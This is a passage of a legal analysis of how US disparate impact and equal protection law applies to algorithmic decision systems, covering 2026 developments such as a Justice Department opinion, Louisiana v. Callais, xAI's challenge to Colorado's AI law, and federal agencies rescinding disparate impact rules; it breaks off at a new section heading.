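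A separate cutoff for each group is the clearest case of unequal treatment. Suppose 500 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and a cutoff of 650 points approves 400 of them in group A but only 300 in group B. Lowering B's cutoff to 620 might approve 400 there too, giving creditworthy people in both groups the same chance. But an applicant with 630 points would get a loan only if she belonged to B. Ho and Xiang compare this to the University of Michigan's admissions system, which gave minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2003. Kim agrees that cutoffs chosen to produce proportional results are probably illegal.

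### Private firms, governments and affirmative action

Private employers and lenders must comply only with the statutes, but a government employer must also satisfy equal protection. If the government has classified people by race, a court applies strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Ricci* the Supreme Court did not decide whether New Haven had also violated the Constitution, and it expressly left open whether a strong basis in evidence would satisfy equal protection.

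Ho and Xiang expect courts to treat most fairness methods as affirmative action. They reject the defence that race is only one input among many, because that was also true of Michigan's admissions system. They see more promise for governments in cases about public contracting, where courts have sometimes allowed numerical preferences. A city could compare minority-owned firms' share of its contracts with their share of qualified firms, look for evidence that its own discrimination had contributed to the gap, and design a remedy of matching size. By analogy, if a university could show that its preference for alumni's children had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it might justify adding 20 points to their scores.

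This gives developers a principled way to decide how large a correction should be, but it leaves out much of the problem. An agency could not easily correct a hiring model whose bias came from an outside company's data, because the agency did not cause that bias. Ho and Xiang acknowledge this limit and warn that the Supreme Court might change the doctrine.

Bent looks for a defence that private employers could use. In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court allowed voluntary affirmative action plans under Title VII where a job category was traditionally segregated and the workforce had a "manifest imbalance". One plan reserved at least half the places on a training scheme for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs roughly matched their share of the local labour force. The other set a goal of hiring three women for 55 expected openings. A plan must not unnecessarily harm other workers, and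 one that reserves a specific number of positions must be temporary. Bent argues that a fairness constraint added while designing a hiring model resembles such a plan more than it resembles New Haven's decision, because it applies to future hiring and doesn't overturn results already announced.

He would extend the defence to an employer with no existing imbalance whose tests show that an unconstrained model would probably create one. This would suit software, because a developer can measure a disparity before anyone applies. But it would require courts to expand a doctrine that has been in tension with *Ricci* since 2009.

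Kim objects that Bent, like Ho and Xiang, starts with affirmative action doctrine. That doctrine supplies an excuse for discrimination, so a developer who relies on it concedes that correcting the model is discrimination. Kim would first ask whether the particular step treats anyone worse because of race. Her order of questions is better, since a developer needs no excuse for removing biased ratings. The articles disagree mainly about the steps in the middle of the table, however. All three treat separate cutoffs as a serious legal problem, and Ho and Xiang accept that *Ricci* may not prevent every refinement of an algorithm, even after an organisation has started using it.

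### Neutral means with a racial aim

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at public and private universities. Harvard is private, but Title VI applies to it because it takes federal money, and the Court treated Title VI as imposing the same standard as the Equal Protection Clause. A private hospital that takes federal money and uses patients' race as an input to a model could be challenged under Title VI on the same grounds.

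The decision makes it much harder for any organisation subject to the constitutional standard to defend using race as a model input or setting separate cutoffs by race. It offers less guidance on neutral rules chosen for their racial effects. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reads it narrowly, as forbidding a university to adjust decisions about particular applicants by race. On that reading, an organisation may still change its criteria for future applicants because the old ones had unequal effects. However, Chief Justice John Roberts warned universities not to recreate the forbidden system through application essays or other means.

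A lawsuit over admissions at Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Virginia, tested this point. In 2020 the school board dropped the entrance exam and reserved places for top students from every middle school in the area. Reviewers did not know applicants' race. Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%, and Coalition for TJ sued, arguing that the board had wanted to change the school's racial makeup. A federal appeals court upheld the policy, partly because Asian American applicants still received offers at a higher rate than applicants overall. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

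The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case sets no precedent. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that a neutral policy can be intentional discrimination if officials adopt it to alter a school's racial composition. He also objected that the appeals court's reasoning would let officials discriminate against any group that still did well afterwards. This is a good objection, because a policy can target a group without pushing it below average.

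Under Alito's view, a government agency that chose a model because it selected fewer white applicants could be discriminating even if the model were race-blind. An agency that chose a model because it made fewer mistakes about Black applicants would have a much stronger defense. The distinction is harder to maintain where places are limited, as at a school, because giving one applicant a place means denying it to another. A lender can sometimes approve additional creditworthy Black applicants without turning down anyone else.

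For now, the law gives some support to neutral corrections. In the 2015 Texas housing case, Justice Kennedy wrote that officials may use race-neutral tools to combat racial isolation, and that being aware of race does not by itself make the effort unlawful. But the Court has since become more hostile to considering race.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta has corrected a live advertising system by race under a settlement with the government. In June 2022 federal prosecutors in New York sued the company, alleging that its algorithms disproportionately showed Black Facebook users ads for homes in majority-Black zip codes and white users ads for homes in majority-white ones. Meta settled and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, an algorithm that adjusts the results of the existing ones.

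While an ad is running, the system compares the people who have seen it with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts how the ad competes for space to make the makeup of the two audiences more similar. Meta doesn't record users' race, so it estimates the racial makeup of each audience with BISG. The system receives these group totals, not individual users' estimated race.

The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the difference between the actual and eligible audiences to 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of the housing ads covered, and by estimated race or ethnicity for 81%. In 2025 Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system with real ads and found that it narrowed the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also criticised the settlement for letting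 Meta close a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in every group. Court oversight was due to end in June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since.

Meta's system aims at a numerical balance between groups, a goal Kim considers the kind most likely to attract a legal challenge. It is still easier to defend than a hiring quota. The Fair Housing Act has no equivalent of Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores, and the system counteracts steering by race that the government said was illegal. A user who misses one ad also loses less than a firefighter who misses a promotion. Because Meta settled, no court had to decide whether those differences make the system lawful.

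## Whether disparate impact law is itself constitutional

New Haven lost *Ricci* because it threw out its firefighters' exam results without strong evidence that using them would be illegal. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed, but he wrote separately to ask how Congress can push employers to act on racial outcomes when the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, a question the Court had avoided. He thought Title VII's disparate impact provisions put "a racial thumb on the scales", and that the ruling "merely postpones the evil day" when the Court would have to decide whether those provisions violate equal protection.

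The Supreme Court had already held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the Constitution does not require a disparate impact rule, and Scalia was asking whether the Constitution allows one.

### Scalia's argument

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The government may not discriminate by race unless it can pass strict scrutiny.
2. It may not make other people discriminate on its behalf.
3. Disparate impact law makes employers look at racial outcomes and change their practices because of them.
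4. Changing a practice because of its racial outcomes is racial discrimination.
5. Disparate impact law must therefore pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do.

The first premise is settled law, and the second is nearly so. In 1964 the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that put each candidate's race on the ballot, even though any discrimination would have come from the voters. It is harder to decide how much pressure makes a law unconstitutional. Nobody thinks an ordinary ban on intentional discrimination is unconstitutional, even though it too gives employers a reason to monitor the makeup of their workforce, because a court can treat an imbalance as evidence of intent.

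The third premise is partly true. An employer can comply without counting anyone by race if it checks that each of its requirements predicts job performance. But validation is expensive, and an employer that wants to know whether it could be sued has to look at its results by race. So the law encourages attention to race more often than it requires it.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Suppose Duke Power had dropped its diploma rule because the rule kept out Black workers. The jobs would have opened to everyone without a diploma, which in 1960 included 66% of North Carolina's white men and 88% of its Black men. Suppose instead that the company had waived the rule only for Black applicants. Under Scalia's argument, both decisions would be made because of race. The waiver clearly discriminates, but dropping the rule, though racially motivated, leaves everyone facing the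 same requirements.

*The War Between Disparate Impact and Equal Protection*, an essay on *Ricci* published by the libertarian Cato Institute, asks when officials may intentionally discriminate to avoid unintended discrimination. That question fits the waiver, but applying it to the dropped rule assumes that dropping the rule is intentional discrimination, which is the point in dispute. Scalia's side still has a point, because white graduates would face more competition once the rule was gone. Justice Alito has also argued in the Virginia school case that a neutral policy can be discriminatory if officials adopt it to change a racial balance.

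Scalia considered one possible defense of disparate impact law, that it is only an "evidentiary tool" that helps courts "smoke out" hidden intent to discriminate. He doubted that Title VII fits this description, because an employer can't escape liability by proving good faith. He ended by suggesting that it was time to think about how to reconcile disparate impact law with equal protection.

### The June 2026 opinion

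In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether her agency's application of Title VII's disparate impact provisions was constitutional. On 9 June the Office answered that it was not. It objected that the EEOC's guidelines allow liability regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards race-based decisions.

The Office interpreted Congress's provisions narrowly and did not conclude that they are void. It relied on constitutional avoidance, which means choosing a reading of a statute that avoids a constitutional problem if the text reasonably allows one. On its reading, disparate impact liability covers only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". A plaintiff would have to rule out the innocent explanations but would not have to prove actual intent.

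The Office's looser standard for business necessity and stricter standard for alternatives both follow from this. If a practice plausibly serves a business purpose, that purpose probably explains why the employer uses it. If an alternative would cost more, the employer probably rejected it for that reason. But if an employer rejects an alternative that has no disadvantages, a court can start to suspect its motives.

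This is a sensible account of how to infer someone's motives but a strained reading of Title VII. The Office's summary would require every plaintiff to prove that there is an equally effective alternative. Chemerinsky (2026) objects in *The assault on civil rights* that nothing in the law creates this burden. He overstates the point, since the statute does include the search for an alternative, but he is right that a plaintiff doesn't need to prove one when the employer's justification has already failed.

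*Griggs* is also hard to fit into this account, because the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power while accepting that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, given the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests. It also cites the fable that Chief Justice Burger used in *Griggs*, in which a host offers a guest milk in a dish the guest can't drink from. The Office reads the fable as being about deliberate exclusion. But Burger went on to write that Congress requires a vessel everyone can use, and that requirement doesn't depend on the host's motives.

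The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes the opinion as a call for the Supreme Court to "update" *Griggs*. That description seems right, and it is awkward because the opinion is supposed to tell an agency what the law already is.

The Office also describes the EEOC's approach as liability for disparities alone. The National Women's Law Center (2026), in a guide to the opinion, replies that the law forbids unjustified practices, not disparities. The Center is right on this point, since even the guidelines let an employer keep a validated test that produces a large disparity.

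### Whom the opinion binds

The EEOC and the Justice Department will follow the opinion, but it does not amend Title VII or bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) notes. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, according to Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026). Judges may find the Office's reasoning persuasive, but they can reject it. In March 2026, a federal court in California rejected the Office's interpretation of the law that funds the CFPB, according to the National Women's Law Center.

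Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the opinion would "now allow businesses to hire based on performance", according to the Justice Department, but businesses could already do that. An employer that stops validating its tests because of the opinion could still lose a private lawsuit.

The Office of Legal Counsel expressly did not address age discrimination. Courts treat race as a suspect classification but not age, so the constitutional objection is much weaker for age claims. The dispute therefore bears on Derek Mobley's race claim against Workday but largely not on his age claim.

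### What *Callais* decided

The Office relied heavily for its reading of Title VII on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting case the Supreme Court had decided six weeks earlier. The case concerned section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids voting rules that result in members of a racial group having less opportunity than other voters to elect the representatives they want. A federal judge had held that Louisiana's 2022 congressional map probably violated section 2 because it lacked a second majority-Black district. The state drew a new map with a second such district, and other voters sued, arguing that the new map sorted people by race.

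The Court ruled six to three for those voters. Justice Alito wrote that complying with section 2 can justify using race to draw districts, but only if section 2 really requires it. Under his narrow reading of the section, a state is liable only when the circumstances strongly suggest that it discriminated intentionally, although a court need not find that it did. Plaintiffs who offer an alternative map must draw it without using race, and it must achieve all the state's lawful goals just as well, including partisan ones.

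Alito gave an example that resembles the search for a less discriminatory model. If a state's mapping software produced many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state could give no legitimate reason for rejecting all of them, the inference of a racial motive would be strong.

Congress had amended section 2 in 1982 so that plaintiffs could win without proving intent. Banks and colleagues report that Justice Elena Kagan complained in dissent that the majority had turned an effects test into a purpose test. They call section 2 perhaps the clearest instruction Congress has ever given to consider racial effects, and they doubt that other disparate impact laws will fare better. They note that five weeks later, in an unsigned order, a majority of the Court referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time.

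That is good evidence of how the current justices are leaning. But the Court did not rule on jobs or housing, and parts of its reasoning don't easily apply to them. Congress passed section 2 to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which the Court reads as forbidding only purposeful discrimination in voting. A law against disparate impact alone would go beyond enforcing that amendment, so the Court had an extra reason to read section 2 narrowly. Congress can regulate private employers, landlords and lenders under its power over interstate commerce, which isn't limited to purposeful discrimination. The reasoning is a greater threat to claims against state governments, because Congress relies on the Fourteenth Amendment to let individuals sue states for damages.

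Chemerinsky adds that the Court already had precedents restricting the use of race in drawing districts, but has none forbidding private employers to consider race to avoid a disparate impact. Its two main decisions on voluntary affirmative action in employment allowed the plans, but they date from 1979 and 1987, and he accepts that the present Court might reconsider them.

Louisiana had also drawn a district to reach a numerical target, a Black majority among the district's adults. An employer that retrains its model until the impact ratio reaches 0.80 has a numerical target too, so *Callais* is a more natural precedent for that practice than for dropping an unnecessary requirement, which involves no target.

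### Defences of the doctrine

Defenders of disparate impact often begin by noting that Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. This is a strong reply to the Office's attempt to reinterpret the statute, since Congress put the burden of justification on employers. But it doesn't answer the constitutional question Scalia raised, because Congress cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids.

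The 2015 Texas housing case is more helpful. Justice Kennedy warned there that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions", and that court orders imposing racial targets or quotas might too. He therefore required proof of causation and gave defendants room to justify their policies. The Office of Legal Counsel cites these limits in support of its own. But Kennedy's majority upheld disparate impact liability without requiring plaintiffs to show that discrimination was likely intentional. He also valued such liability partly as a way to counteract unconscious prejudice, which is unintentional.

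The case is still only a partial defence, because the Court interpreted the Fair Housing Act and did not rule directly on equal protection.

The most direct defence against Scalia's argument is that noticing a group's outcomes is different from classifying individuals. Banks and colleagues point out that an AI system can produce a racial disparity, or use proxies for race, without anyone thinking about race. A human decision-maker considers race only when somebody looks at the disparity and tries to reduce it. Even then, an employer that removes a useless test after looking at group totals applies one rule to every applicant. The National Women's Law Center gives the example of an employer that stops rejecting people with poor credit histories. The old policy may have excluded Black applicants more often, but white applicants with poor credit also benefit from the change.

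Disparate impact law also protects everyone. If only minorities could bring disparate impact claims, the law would itself classify people by race. Some scholars have argued for limiting claims in this way, but the Office of Legal Counsel rejects that view, citing a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups equally from disparate treatment. The Office is probably right about this, but it also thinks that applying the law equally does not remove the pressure the law puts on employers.

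According to Banks and colleagues, the constitutional scholar Richard Primus concluded in 2003 that equal protection does not forbid disparate impact statutes. The Office borrows his phrase "evidentiary device" but does not adopt his conclusion. After *Ricci*, Primus treated the constitutional danger as more serious. In *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010), he described the doctrine as requiring employers to classify their workforce by race and then allocate social goods on that basis, which is close to Scalia's view.

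Primus suggested that *Ricci* need not make disparate impact law unconstitutional. On one reading, New Haven erred by harming visible victims, identifiable firefighters who had earned promotions and lost them. Most of the doctrine would survive on that reading, because changing a practice for future applicants rarely takes anything from a particular person.

The distinction between noticing and classifying is convincing when an employer finds a disparity, asks what caused it and removes an unjustified requirement. It is much less convincing when an employer keeps changing requirements until the results reach the racial balance it wants. If the Constitution forbids only the second practice, courts can prevent it with limits like Kennedy's, without abandoning liability for unintended harm.

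### When nobody intended the disparity

Suppose the courts adopted the Office's reading, and an employer used a model to predict how long new workers would stay. The developer trained the model on records from a plant where Black workers left early because supervisors mistreated them, so it gives low scores to applicants who resemble those workers. The developer used those records because they were available, and nobody thought about their racial effect.

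Under the ordinary standard, the employer would have to show that the model is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff could then propose retraining it without that plant's records. Under the Office's standard, keeping staff is a valid purpose and the model helps achieve it, so the employer's defence would almost certainly succeed. The plaintiff would win only by proving that the retrained model was equally effective, after counting its cost, and would lose if that was reasonably debatable.

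In the earlier choice among three lending models, model B had a much smaller disparity than model A, and their error rates were so close that the difference could have been chance. It is debatable whether B is as effective as A, so a plaintiff who proposed B would probably lose under the same standard.

A disparity is also weaker evidence of discriminatory intent when that intent is rare. Suppose that half of all employers want to exclude Black workers, that 90% of those employers adopt a requirement with a large disparity, and that 30% of the others do so by accident. Out of 100 employers, 45 have a disparity on purpose and 15 have one by accident, so a disparity indicates a 75% chance of intent. If only two employers in 100 have that intent, the same rates give expected numbers of 1.8 on purpose and 29.4 by accident. The chance of intent falls to about 6%, although the rejected applicants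 are no better off.

More accurate models may weaken the inference further. Banks and colleagues observe that the barriers of the civil rights era often caused mistakes as well as disparities, so removing them improved both accuracy and fairness. But a model that picks up real inequalities may become more accurate while its disparities grow, and its accuracy then provides an innocent explanation for them.

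The Office's reading would still apply to a firm that chose a model for its racial effect and hid that reason. It would also apply to some firms that refused a free and clearly equivalent alternative, although a firm might refuse one out of inertia. The reading would give firms a reason not to look for alternatives, because a firm that never looks has none to refuse until a plaintiff offers one.

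Whether this is a flaw depends on what disparate impact law is for. If it exists to catch wrongdoers, an employer with no bad motive should not be liable. But *Griggs* and the 1991 statute are easier to read as rules against unnecessary barriers, and a barrier that software creates by accident can be just as unnecessary as a deliberate one.

### Colorado's law and xAI's lawsuit

The same constitutional argument is now before a court in a case about AI. In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, which required companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". High-risk systems were those that helped make important decisions, such as who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job. The statute defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic.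 It exempted certain efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

xAI, which makes the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026, before the law had taken effect. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes xAI's claims that the law compels speech, regulates business outside Colorado, is vague and violates equal protection. The federal government joined the suit on xAI's side on 24 April, its first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

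The Justice Department (2026) objects to both the duty to prevent disparities and the diversity exception. A court could accept one objection and reject the other, so they need separate answers.

The objection to the duty is Scalia's argument applied to software. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the government's claim that companies can't prevent disparate outcomes without using race, sex and religion when they build and run their models. If that makes a law unconstitutional, much of Title VII's disparate impact rule is unconstitutional too. But the claim is too broad, because a company can measure outcomes by race and then fix a faulty target or remove an unreliable input without giving the model anyone's race.

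The government has a better argument that the law pressures companies to equalize results across groups. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes its complaint that companies would have to monitor and correct their systems "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". A cautious company might adjust its model until the groups' results match. But the statute covered only unlawful discrimination and required only reasonable care, so a company with a justified model had a good argument for leaving it alone.

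The exception faces a different objection, which is that Colorado forbade discrimination in general but permitted it for causes the state approved of. A state would find it hard to defend a law that let a lender add points to Black applicants' scores but not to white applicants' scores, especially now that the Supreme Court has ended race-conscious admissions. Colorado's exception was narrower and covered systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants, such as software that helps a university advertise in neighbourhoods it has neglected. A state exception also could not excuse anyone from Title VII. A court that found the exception unconstitutional might be able to strike it out and leave the duty in place.

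No court has decided either question. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered Weiser not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Weiser had agreed to the pause, partly because the legislature might replace the law, so the order is not a sign that the judge thought xAI would win.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, before the old law was due to take effect on 30 June. The judge's order also covers the new law. It gives xAI until 28 days after the state adopts final rules under that law to request an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. As of 16 November, the docket showed no such request and no ruling on the merits.

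### Would preventing disparities make models less truthful?

Brett Shumate, who heads the Justice Department's Civil Division, said that laws like Colorado's force AI models to "produce false results". Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* reports that xAI similarly alleged it would have to give up its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on matters such as racial justice.

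A model's estimate that an applicant has a 7% chance of default may be too high or too low. Whether to lend at that risk is a choice, and it isn't true or false. A lender can sometimes narrow a racial gap just by moving its cutoff, without changing any scores.

Some corrections make a model's results more useful without making them less accurate. For example, switching the target of Optum's hospital software from cost to illness narrowed the racial gap because illness was the right thing to predict. Choosing between two equally accurate models doesn't reduce overall accuracy either, although it changes which people receive wrong predictions.

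Shumate's claim is right about a cruder correction that forces a model to predict the same average for both groups. If 80% of one group's applicants would repay and 50% of another's, such a model might predict an average of 65% for each, which is 15 points too low for the first group and 15 too high for the second. A disparity penalty can also push a model towards less accurate predictions. Banks and colleagues accept that reducing disparities may lower accuracy when groups really differ, but they cite a 2021 study by Kit Rodolfa and colleagues that found negligible trade-offs in several public policy problems.

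Colorado's 2024 law did not expressly require equal predictions. It is uncertain whether "reasonable care" would have led companies to equalize predictions in practice, because the state never enforced the law and no court interpreted the phrase.

xAI's worry about ideology is harder to connect to a law about high-risk decisions. A bank's estimate of default risk is not a statement about racial justice, and Grok's answer to a question about history does not decide whether anyone gets a loan. The connection is closer if an employer uses Grok to rank job applicants. xAI might then have to retrain the model to change its rankings, and retraining a general-purpose model can affect its answers on other subjects. That would be a reason to correct the hiring tool separately where possible, but it does not show that the corrected rankings would be false.

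## Who can still enforce disparate impact law

Most federal agencies no longer enforce disparate impact law, so enforcement falls to private plaintiffs and some states. Their options depend on the field, because the rule against unintended disparities comes from a different kind of legal text in each.

A statute is a law passed by Congress, and only Congress can repeal it, though a court can strike it down. Agencies adopt rules under powers that statutes give them. Some rules bind the public, while others, called interpretive rules, only explain how the agency reads the statute. An enforcement policy sets out which cases an agency's staff should pursue. A legal opinion, such as one from the Office of Legal Counsel, gives the executive branch its lawyers' view of what the law means.

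When an agency withdraws a rule, drops a type of case or follows a new legal opinion, the statute stays the same, and people with a right to sue under it keep that right. Courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, because the Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

Sometimes an agency's text does affect liability. Title VII protects an employer that relied in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretations. On 29 June 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, and DirectEmployers (2026) notes that employers can't use them as a defence for anything they do afterwards. The same protection could hurt plaintiffs if the EEOC published its own version of the Justice Department's narrow reading of disparate impact, because an employer that followed it might escape liability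 even if a court later rejected that reading.

### Federal agencies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to review their rules and consider repealing those that impose it. His stated reason was that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination whenever outcomes differ. This describes the law poorly, because a practice with unequal outcomes can still be found job-related, as Boston's hair test was.

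After the order, an internal **EEOC** memo set out a plan to close almost all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by 30 September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A charge is the complaint a worker must file with the agency before suing under Title VII. When the agency closes a charge, it issues a letter that allows the worker to sue. But the worker loses a free investigator with the power to demand the employer's records, which is a serious loss for someone rejected by software.

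The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule and the standards for validating tests. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission went to the White House for review in October 2026. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, but the EEOC had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

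The EEOC has split the rescission in two, listing the interpretive parts for final action without first proposing the change, but treating the record-keeping parts as a proposal. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) found no explanation for the split in the agenda. A likely reason is that Title VII lets the agency make binding rules only about procedure, records and reporting, as the EEOC acknowledges. The interpretive parts never bound anyone, so dropping them won't change what an employer has to prove in court. Dropping the record-keeping parts could matter more, because they require employers to keep the data either side would use to calculate selection rates.

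The rescission would not stop other agencies from using the guidelines. But the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed them from its hiring regulations in July 2026, citing the Justice Department's opinion on Title VII.

On 7 December the EEOC voted to stop hearing class claims from federal employees, so workers with similar complaints about a government hiring tool would have to bring a class action in federal court. NPR reports that federal employees are also no longer guaranteed a hearing before an administrative judge.

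**Agencies that fund programmes.** Title VI's ban on unintended disparities exists only in agencies' rules, so repealing a rule ends the liability as well as the enforcement. The Justice Department repealed its provisions in December 2025 (National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026)) and the Education Department in July (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)). The health department has also issued a final rule on disparate impact (KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026)). In March, the Labor Department sent the White House a final rule that would cut back protections for people in government programmes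 (Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026)).

After these repeals, the health department can no longer use its Title VI rule against a hospital whose software, like Optum's, unintentionally gives Black patients less help than equally sick white ones. A later administration could restore the rule, but it would have to repeat the rulemaking process.

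The **CFPB** published a new version of Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". As NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains, the new version states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion now violates the rule only if it acts as a proxy that someone designed or applied intending to help or hurt a protected group.

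A bank that picks postcodes to keep Black customers out would still violate the new rule, but the lender in town two would not if nobody there meant the neighbourhood to stand in for a group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that decisions about where to advertise will no longer count as discouragement by themselves, which gives lenders more freedom to target online ads. A for-profit lender may no longer use race or sex to decide who qualifies for a special credit programme.

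The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on the credit statute in June, after the CFPB had published its rule, so the opinion supports the rule but cannot have been its basis. Other credit regulators have made similar changes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has abandoned it too, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement*.

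In September 2025 HUD told its staff to prioritize cases of intentional discrimination. In January 2026 it proposed deleting its disparate impact rule, but it had apparently not finalized the deletion by early December. HUD adopted the rule in 2013 and replaced it in 2020, but a court blocked the replacement, and HUD restored the original in 2023.

HUD argues that its reading of the Fair Housing Act has carried no special weight since *Loper Bright*, so it should leave the matter to the courts. This argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to the CFPB's new reading of the credit statute. HUD also says that deleting the rule "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations". Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* agrees that the protections would survive but predicts that they would become harder to enforce. Tenants could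 still bring claims, but they would lose the only national statement of what they have to prove.

### What private plaintiffs can still do

| Field | Can someone sue over an unintended disparity? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Yes, under Title VII | Getting the employer's or vendor's data |
| Housing, including mortgages | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | Proving causation, sometimes before seeing any records |
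| Other credit | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading | The new rule, and lenders' reliance on it |
| Federally funded programmes | No | The Supreme Court's decision in *Sandoval* |

A worker normally has 90 days to sue after receiving the EEOC's letter. That is little time, especially for someone whose charge the agency closed without investigating. Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the Justice Department's constitutional arguments in these cases, so even a strong claim may take longer and cost more.

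Housing plaintiffs can go to court without first filing a complaint with HUD. In practice, they often depend on private nonprofits, which handle most housing discrimination complaints. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts 20,805 complaints handled by these groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. The count excludes complaints handled by HUD and the state agencies it funds, because HUD refused to share its data. The drop is poor evidence that discrimination declined, since the government tried to cut the nonprofits' funding that same year and most of them reduced their services. Private enforcement therefore depends partly on federal funding.

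Credit is the most uncertain field. A mortgage applicant can use the Fair Housing Act, but someone seeking a car loan or a credit card has to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Even then, the statute protects lenders that follow the agency's rules in good faith, including rules a court later throws out. A lender could argue that this covers any model it used while the new rule was in force. The borrower could reply that the rule doesn't require lenders to use any particular model, so there was nothing for the lender to follow.

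Lenders still have a reason to be careful, because borrowers generally have five years to sue under the credit statute. A loan decision made today could end up in court in 2031, and by then a different administration may have changed the rule.

### The suit over the credit rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB on 27 May 2026 to overturn the new rule. One of the other plaintiffs, SolasAI, sells software for finding less discriminatory models. The Alliance argues that the rule lets lenders use models that needlessly exclude creditworthy people, without requiring them to adopt a fairer alternative.

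The plaintiffs contend that the rule contradicts the statute and that the CFPB adopted it improperly. The agency allowed only 32 days for comments and didn't convene a required panel on small businesses, and the plaintiffs say it failed to answer many objections. They also dispute the acting director's authority to hold the post. The Alliance used four language models to analyse more than 64,500 comments and found that 96% of the unique ones opposed removing disparate impact. This finding is politically striking, but it carries little legal weight because an agency doesn't have to follow the majority of its commenters.

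To support its reading of the statute, NCLC cites Senate and House committee reports from the 1970s indicating that Congress wanted the *Griggs* approach to apply to credit. It also argues that Congress amended the Act several times without rejecting the effects test. Both are good evidence of what Congress intended. NCLC is less convincing when it argues that *Griggs* interpreted the credit statute's phrase "on the basis of". That phrase appears in Chief Justice Burger's opinion, but the part of Title VII he was interpreting uses "because of". The current Supreme Court also tends to give a statute's words more weight than committee reports. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the case will probably reach the Court, and the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

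The plaintiffs didn't ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule while she considers it, so it remains in effect. The two sides will finish their written arguments on 12 January 2027. If Howell finds only a procedural fault, the CFPB could fix it and adopt the same rule again. A ruling that the statute covers disparate impact would help borrowers much more, though it wouldn't make the CFPB bring any cases.

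### States with their own rules

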